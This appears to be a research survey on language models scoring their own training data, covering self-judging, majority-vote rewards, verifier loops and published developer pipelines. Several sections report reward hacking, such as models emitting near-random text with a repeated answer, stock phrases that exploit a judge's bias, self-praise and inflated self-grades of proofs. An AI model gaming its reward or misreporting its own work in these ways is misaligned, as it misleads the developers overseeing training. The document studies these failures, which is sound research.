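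In this test, requiring the judge that was scoring its own work to write a solution first slightly increased the gap, to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same requirement reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, a more capable judge.

The remedy can also require more computation. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems first, a Qwen3-4B model, could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The extra reasoning may explain some of that judge's advantage in those runs.

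Zhou also used the solving judge as the training reward, this time hiding the response until the judge had answered. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation disappeared. But accuracy stayed roughly flat, and it had changed little with the answer key either. The method needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, so it cannot be applied directly to essays or advice.

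### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also score its answers without judging them, by solving each problem several times separately and taking a majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used such votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

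When the model scored itself, its accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak on each of three training sets. On two of the sets, the peak matched that of training with true answers. On the third, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training with true answers kept improving the model.

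When the model collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting distribution. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This behaviour maximises the reward because answers that are all the same always agree. It is also more extreme than the result of the likelihood update worked through earlier, which treats prompts separately and so makes the model certain of one answer per prompt.

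Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took the majority votes from the starting model once and never updated them. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving over three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with true answers.

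Researchers can find the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's votes agree most. The starting model's majority answer is presumably right more often on these problems, so training reinforces fewer wrong answers.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose that 10 of 16 answers agree on a wrong result, 4 are right, and 2 give another wrong result. The majority vote rewards the 10 and withholds reward from the 4, so 14 of the 16 rewards are incorrect. If the model becomes more confident, and 13 answers agree on the error while 3 are right, all 16 rewards are incorrect. When the majority answer is right, every reward is correct.

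They also tested which kind of incorrect reward does more damage by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on generated arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately corrupting the rewards. With the total amount of error held constant, the model ended up less accurate when more of the error came from rewarding wrong answers rather than withholding reward from right ones. Rewarding a wrong answer trains the model towards it, whereas withholding a reward weakens the training towards a right one. So if two scorers have the same error rate, the stricter one should be safer.

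Their remedy, RLER, trains two versions of the model side by side. Each version writes 8 of the 16 answers to a problem, and RLER pools their votes. When agreement is weak, RLER gives partial reward to minority answers and trains on fewer of the majority ones. The two versions mostly train on different problems, which keeps their mistakes from becoming too similar. Tan and colleagues merge them into one model at the end.

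They compared the method with other rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems and testing it on six competition and mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own judgment of each answer | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of votes for the answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Match with the majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
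| Pooled votes (RLER) | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Match with the true answer | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training on the model's own judgments nearly halved its accuracy. With single-model rewards generally, incorrect rewards accumulated during training, mostly for wrong answers, and accuracy eventually stopped rising. RLER achieved most of the benefit of training with the true answers, and it kept improving as Tan and colleagues increased the training data from 8,000 to about a million examples.

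RLER's success is consistent with the failure of Zhou's panel because the two methods combine different things. The panel combined opinions about an answer that every judge could see, while RLER combines answers that two models reached without seeing each other's work. Under RLER, a persuasive explanation earns no reward unless other attempts reach the same result. A mistake that both models make would still earn a reward.

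### Asking the model whether it is right

Self-judging can work at first. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems and then asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in runs that used true answers.

This result is much better than Zhou's, on the same benchmark and with a model from the same family. This is probably because the model was free to write out its reasoning, so it could produce better solutions. Using the true answers raised accuracy by about 60 points in this set-up and by only 3 in Zhou's. Base models also often fail for non-mathematical reasons, such as not finishing or not presenting a final answer properly, which a judge can easily detect.

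When Rentschler and Roberts kept training well after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions had turned into stock phrases that repeated the final answer or declared it the only logical conclusion. The judge was apparently biased towards "yes" verdicts, and training had led the generator to wording that triggered this bias. Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen and from other developers, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

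A small number of true answers did prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer on a random share of training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined slightly when it was 1%. They suggest that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness, but they did not test that explanation. A longer run might also show that 1% only delays the collapse. Answers the judge has seen can no longer serve as a hidden check, so developers would need to keep others aside for monitoring.

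Both of these loops were also tested with frozen and updated scorers, a comparison missing from the open-ended experiments. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference in accuracy between a judge that changed with the model and a frozen copy of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues got similar peak accuracy from fixed votes and updated ones. Updating the scorer brought no clear benefit in either experiment, and it made training less stable in the voting experiment.

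### Do the gains compound?

A loop would compound if each round made the next one more productive. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The solver has to work out who is who, and the puzzles get harder with more people.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. The model checked each of its answers several times. An answer counted as good if it passed enough checks and bad if it failed enough, and they discarded those in between. They then trained the model on pairs of good and bad answers with DPO.

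Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third, gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Each round's figure is the best result from several cut-offs. In the third round, the other three cut-offs gave 40.4% to 42.6%, below the 43.3% at which the round began. Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the third round may not have improved accuracy.

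Accuracy reached 46.6% after one round with true answers, higher than after three rounds of self-scoring. When Qi and colleagues used self-scoring in the first round and true answers in the second, accuracy reached 53.2%, so the model still had plenty of room to improve when self-scoring stopped helping.

They then tried moving from easier puzzles to harder ones, with four or five people, in the second stage.

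| Scorer on easier puzzles | Scorer on harder puzzles | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | 44.8% |
| True answers | The model | 48.0% |
| The model | True answers | 53.3% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

Self-scoring in the first stage worked as well as using true answers, if the second stage used true answers. The model could supply its own training signal on puzzles it already solved fairly often, but that signal was much weaker on harder puzzles.

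Self-scoring came closer to matching training with true answers when the model was larger. In one variant, the model revised answers it had rejected, then trained on pairs of a rejected answer and a revision it accepted. This raised Gemma 3 12B from 47.5% to 52.8%, against 53.6% with true answers. The comparison slightly favours self-scoring, because the version with true answers trained only on unrevised answers. Revision did not help the 1-billion-parameter model, which stayed at 7.8%, while true answers raised it to 12.5%.

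Qi and colleagues also found that self-scoring raised accuracy on single attempts but hardly changed the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, as the sharpening explanation predicts.

This limit has causes besides an imperfect judge. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) used a checker that makes no mistakes. Strozzi gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and the model wrote a short program to reproduce it. An exact interpreter ran the program on further examples. In each of two rounds, Strozzi trained the model only on its own programs that passed.

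| Attempts per task | Easier tasks: before training | Easier tasks: after | Harder tasks: before training | Harder tasks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model solved more tasks than the starting model with 8 attempts per task, but fewer with 64. On the easier tasks, the starting model gained 22 points from the extra attempts, while the trained model gained only 8.5 because it had concentrated its probability on fewer programs. The starting model solved more tasks at 64 attempts in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. Averaged over those runs, the improvement at 8 attempts also shrank, from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

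Tan and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Majority-vote training raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 7.7 points. Even RLER finished slightly below the starting model on that measure.

Strozzi cautions that the finding comes from one model, one type of task and two rounds, and that the training had no mechanism for exploring programs the model rarely writes. Strozzi contrasts this training with ProRL, a much longer form of reinforcement learning that reportedly solved problems the starting model had failed on every attempt. Concentrating probability is also useful in practice, since most users ask a question once rather than 64 times.

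Correct rewards do not guarantee lasting gains either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with a simple form of reinforcement learning. A program that ran the code supplied the reward, so the model had no influence over its own score. In a single run, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

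In Lin's collapse, the reward fell along with performance because the two were the same measurement, whereas in the self-scoring loops the reward rose as accuracy fell. Lin's collapse therefore looks more like a failure of the training algorithm than like reward hacking. A developer who sees accuracy fall should check whether the reward is rising or falling before blaming the scorer.

Penalties for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. Lin compared two such penalties with unpenalized training over three consecutive runs of 50 steps each. All nine runs peaked at 94% or higher, and eight ended at 22% or lower. Stopping early and continuing from the best checkpoint worked better, raising final performance from 11.8% to 22.2% over ten shorter consecutive runs. GRPO, which compares the rewards within each group of answers, reached 20.7% without early stopping, although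 performance still fell by about 17 points from its peak within each run.

### Telling improvement from noise

Counting which problems a model gains and loses tests new ability more directly than average accuracy does, but chance successes can look like gains. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran Qwen3-8B twice without further training on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, with 128 attempts per problem in each run. In the first run, the model failed every attempt on 25 problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. By a common measure of new ability, it would have learned 28% of the previously unsolved problems, although the model had not changed.

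The seven false gains came from ordinary sampling error. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but that was partly luck. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, 5.8% of the unreached problems still counted as gains under the stricter rule.

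Testing with a single answer per problem is no more reliable, even when the model always chooses its most probable next token. Between two runs on 200 easier problems, the same untrained model appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 and gain the ability to solve 6. Most of these changes came from how the server batches requests, which slightly alters the model's calculations.

Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline with 1,408 attempts per problem. They compared each trained model with this baseline problem by problem, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of problems. The test found no gains on evaluations of the untrained model that they had left out of the baseline.

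The untrained model had solved each of 22 AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, improved 8 to 11 of them. Three forms of self-training, including one that kept only answers matching the answer key, improved at most 2. This supports the view that self-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, while another model's answers can add new ones. On the 10 problems that the untrained model had never solved, there were too few gains of any kind to draw a conclusion.

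Self-training also made the model stop solving some problems. Of 1,163 problems that it had solved some of the time, it lost between 88 and 106, compared with about 8 apparent losses for an untrained model. Xu and colleagues had chosen problems near the edge of the model's ability, where losses are easiest to detect, so the rate on ordinary problems would be lower. The ratio of losses to gains also varied between runs of one self-training method that differed only in their random seed. These runs lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one they gained, so a single run could have suggested either a net gain or a net loss.

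## What developers of released models report about their own pipelines

Most of the self-scoring experiments trained small models for a few rounds. Developers of released models work at a much larger scale, and several have described their pipelines in technical reports. In the seven pipelines covered here, the main scorer came from the developer's own models, but people, programs or known answers supplied part of the signal.

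### Written principles in place of human labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. Anthropic started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, following principles drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, without selecting among them by score.

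In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a pretrained model from the same series chose the less harmful one according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues combined these 182,831 machine comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined set, and used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The machine labels were complete before reinforcement learning began, so the labelling standard could not change during that training.

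With too much training, the assistant still learned to hack the reward, becoming overly harsh or adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%. One remedy was to restrict them to between 40% and 60%, which gave better results. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a score gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies only 0.4. The restriction keeps the direction of each preference but greatly reduces the effect of a confident mistake.

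Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels of harm. However, Bai and colleagues had told them to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless answers that avoided the question. The people who supplied the earlier labels were not told this, and their labels probably rewarded evasive answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the different instructions.

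### Human comparisons in every round

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons and fitted one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to every prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer. Meta also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the large model's selected answers. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only this fine-tuning on selected answers, and then it added reinforcement learning.

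Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. If a reward model lacks knowledge that the chat model has, it may score an invented fact above an accurate one. The shared starting point gives both models the same knowledge, which reduces that risk but also makes them more likely to share errors.

Meta's helpfulness reward model matched human preferences on 81% of pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of pairs with a negligible difference. Best-of-n selection often requires choosing between top candidates of similar quality, where such a model is little better than chance. Meta also kept collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers, so that the reward model's training data resembled the answers it had to score.

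Even with fresh labels, the third version, which trained only on answers from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. The reward model's scores may still have been accurate, because a skill can disappear when few examples of it survive selection.

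### Llama 3 and the limits of its own code

Most of the fine-tuning data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) was model-generated. Meta again used a reward model to choose the best answer to each prompt, typically from 10 to 30 candidates. It then filtered the data with two scores. The top quarter of reward model scores counted as high quality. A Llama 3 checkpoint also graded general answers for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and only full marks counted as high quality.

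The two scorers often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either rated it highly, because this recovered the most good examples on an internal test. This rule can also let through more bad examples than either scorer would alone. If each scorer wrongly passed 20% of bad examples and their errors were independent, the rule would keep 36% of them.

In Meta's early experiments with code, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own data did not help and could even make it worse.

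Meta checked Llama 3's generated coding data by running the code. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random code snippets, then solved them. Meta checked each solution with a parser and a linter (a tool that detects common coding errors) and ran it against tests that the model also wrote. If a solution failed any check, the model received the error messages and tried again. Only exchanges that passed every check entered the final set of about one million. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

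Running the code provided information from outside the model, but the model also wrote the tests, and after a failure it could change them instead of the program. If the model misinterpreted a problem, it could write an incorrect program and incorrect tests that the program passed.

Tests can't easily check code documentation and explanations, so Meta had Llama 3 write an explanation of existing code, reconstruct the code from the explanation alone, and grade the result against the original. Meta kept the examples with the highest grades. The model was scoring its own output, but it had the original code as a reference.

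Some coding answers mixed prose with code fragments that could not run. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored these answers, which could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta initially kept only those with both points. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter removed too many answers to difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until those models accepted them, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

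This repair adds a risk, because each revision gives the judge another chance to accept a flawed answer. If a judge accepts flawed answers 20% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, it has a 67% chance of accepting at least one of five flawed revisions. Meta reports better results with the revised data, so the benefit of keeping hard prompts apparently outweighed the harm from any such errors.

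### Mostly synthetic data and a small human set

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that models wrote more than 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half for fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training.

NVIDIA built its reward model on the same 340-billion-parameter base model that it was training as an assistant. The reward model predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the overall score is a weighted sum of these ratings. NVIDIA removed generated dialogues that scored below a fixed cut-off, but does not report what the cut-off was.

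Ratings should suit a fixed cut-off better than Bradley–Terry scores, because a rating is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt. But when NVIDIA scored another model's answers, the ones to generated prompts got higher helpfulness ratings on average than the ones to real users' requests, and NVIDIA concludes that the real requests were harder. A single cut-off would therefore tend to remove more answers to real requests, much as Meta's strict filter removed hard coding examples.

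To judge the responses in its preference pairs, NVIDIA used known correct answers or a checking program where it could. For other prompts, it first had a language model compare each pair twice, once in each order, and kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed. It later switched to the reward model. On a set of hard comparisons, of the kind preference pairs often require, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, barely better than chance.

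NVIDIA also used the size of the reward gap between two answers, which DPO ignores. It developed a variant of DPO that trains the model to match the difference between the two rewards. Performance improved over three rounds of this training. The variant should avoid pushing the model far from a good answer that scored only slightly below the preferred one, but it also lets a large scoring error affect training more than a small one.

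NVIDIA first generated data with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model from another developer, and used it to train an early version of Nemotron. That version surpassed Mixtral and generated the next round of data. NVIDIA was still pre-training the base model, so each round also started from a stronger base. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to both the better base and the better data, but its results don't show how much each contributed.

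### The model's own votes and comparisons

DeepSeek used the trained model's own judgments as feedback in reinforcement learning. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used tools to check tasks such as mathematics and code where possible. For more general questions, DeepSeek-V3 evaluated answers by voting, guided by written principles as in Anthropic's method. DeepSeek says this significantly improved performance on subjective evaluations but gives no figures.

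*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of a self-judging system. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 as an open-weight model with one trillion parameters. Its pipeline used filtering first and self-scoring later.

Moonshot used the filtering stage to teach the model to use software tools. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones, then created tasks with explicit success criteria. Models simulated the users and most of the tools. A judge model compared each attempt with the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful attempts as training data. For coding tasks, Moonshot also used real environments to check whether programs passed their tests.

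The later stage trained the model on open-ended requests, with the model itself as the critic:

1. Moonshot first taught the model to judge, using public and in-house preference data.
2. The model wrote several responses to an open-ended prompt.
3. Acting as critic, it compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranked them.
4. Reinforcement learning made the higher-ranked responses more likely.
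5. Meanwhile, the model also answered questions with checkable results, and Moonshot used those answers to keep updating the critic.

If r is a response's reward, r̄ the average reward for its prompt, and p and p₀ the response's new and old probabilities, the loss for that response is

(r − r̄ − τ log(p/p₀))²

where τ controls the size of the update. The loss is zero when p/p₀ equals e^((r − r̄)/τ). With τ at 0.5, for example, a response 0.2 above the average would become about 1.5 times as likely. This is close to the exponential reweighting in the theory of repeated selection, with a smaller τ giving stricter selection. As with preference pairs, raising every score for a prompt by the same amount changes nothing.

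The fifth step is meant to keep the critic accurate as the model changes. Its value depends on whether practice at recognizing correct mathematics also improves the critic's judgments of advice or fiction. The practice could plausibly help it catch errors of reasoning, but it could become excellent at checking equations and still overrate confident prose. Moonshot's account of the critic includes no comparison with a frozen one, so it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over.

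Two of the rubrics target reward hacking directly. One forbids opening a response by complimenting the user. The other forbids explaining why the response is a good answer, which blocks the kind of self-praise that spread in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Moonshot also capped response length by task type and penalized responses that exceeded the cap.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the subject is uncertain, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. This bias comes from the rubrics themselves, so training the critic further on mathematics would not remove it.

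On July 17, 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. The votes are a useful outside check on the finished model, but they can't show how much of its performance came from the self-critic rather than from pre-training, tool data or checkable tasks.

### A proof writer and a verifier trained in turn

Unlike open-ended writing, a mathematical proof is either valid or not, but it may have no final answer to check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs and a verifier to grade them, and used each to improve the other.

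The developers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete argument, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The developers trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted score and the expert's, provided its output used the required format.

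A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. Because the meta-verifier's grade was also part of the reward, the increase is not independent evidence of improvement.

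The proof writer started from the trained verifier's parameters. Even so, when it wrote and assessed a proof in one attempt, it tended to call the proof correct when the separate verifier could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding accurate self-assessment. For a response in the required format, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the quality of the writer's self-analysis. If m is 1 throughout, the possible outcomes include:

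| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets more reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and much more for fixing it. A high self-grade helps here only if it matches the verifier's grade, whereas in Africa and Ting's wireheading experiment the self-grade was itself the reward.

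As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. The meta-verifier then checked every analysis that reported a problem, and a majority of its verdicts decided whether the problem was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a score of 1. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

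If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent analyses will find it. But if the verifier cannot recognize the flaw, repeated analyses will not help, and the false proof will be labeled as perfect in the next verifier's training data. Automatic labels replaced all human labels in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no rate of agreement.

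The next verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's proof-writing and verifying skills. The proof writer and the verifier therefore became closely related, and the outside signal weakened just as the proofs became harder.

Experts graded the final proofs, so the competition results are the best evidence that this did not ruin the verifier. With extensive search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the highest human score was 90.

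For each problem, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses checking each one. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed every check, and on most of the others the model correctly identified what was wrong. The verifier could therefore still tell good proofs from bad ones under strong selection. The results do not isolate the effect of the training rounds with automatic labels, so expert labels from earlier training rounds may account for much of the success.

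### Comparing the pipelines

The table runs roughly from separate reward models to models that judge their own current answers.

| Pipeline | What scored the data | Relation to the trained model | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Reward model, best of several answers | Started from chat-model checkpoints | New human comparisons as training proceeded |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Reward model, with a cut-off and preference pairs | Same base model | About 20,000 human-annotated examples, known answers, checking programs |
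| Constitutional AI | Pretrained model, then a reward model fitted partly to its choices | Same model series | Human helpfulness comparisons, written principles |
| Llama 3 | Reward model, Llama 3 judges, code checks | Judges were Llama 3 checkpoints, including earlier versions | Human preferences, running the code |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Verifier and meta-verifier | Writer started from the verifier, and later verifiers inherited both skills | Expert grades, then automatic labels in the last two rounds |
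| Kimi K2 | The model's comparisons of its own answers | The model itself, updated during training | Preference data, human-written rubrics, checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The model's votes | The model itself | Written principles, tools for checkable tasks |

In the last two pipelines, the strongest outside signal came from tasks other than the ones the model judged for itself. Rentschler and Roberts prevented collapse with true answers from the same set of mathematics problems as the self-scored answers, so their result may not apply to these pipelines.

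### Gaps in the public record

Developers usually change many parts of a pipeline at once and report the quality of the finished model. Few reports compare the filter with random selection or change only the scorer. Even when developers describe their methods, they often leave out important details. Lambert notes that the literature contains little information about which prompts developers use for rejection sampling, how they choose a reward model, or how they order the stages.

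When these reports describe a failure, they usually also describe a fix, as with Llama 2's poems and Llama 3's code. A developer that abandoned a self-scoring loop would have less reason to describe it, so published reports probably make such loops look more reliable than they are.

Developers of the strongest models disclose little about how they score and select training data. Releasing the weights doesn't reveal this either, because a model's parameters don't show which examples a filter rejected. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, it promised the weights by July 27, 2026, but left the details of training to a later technical report.
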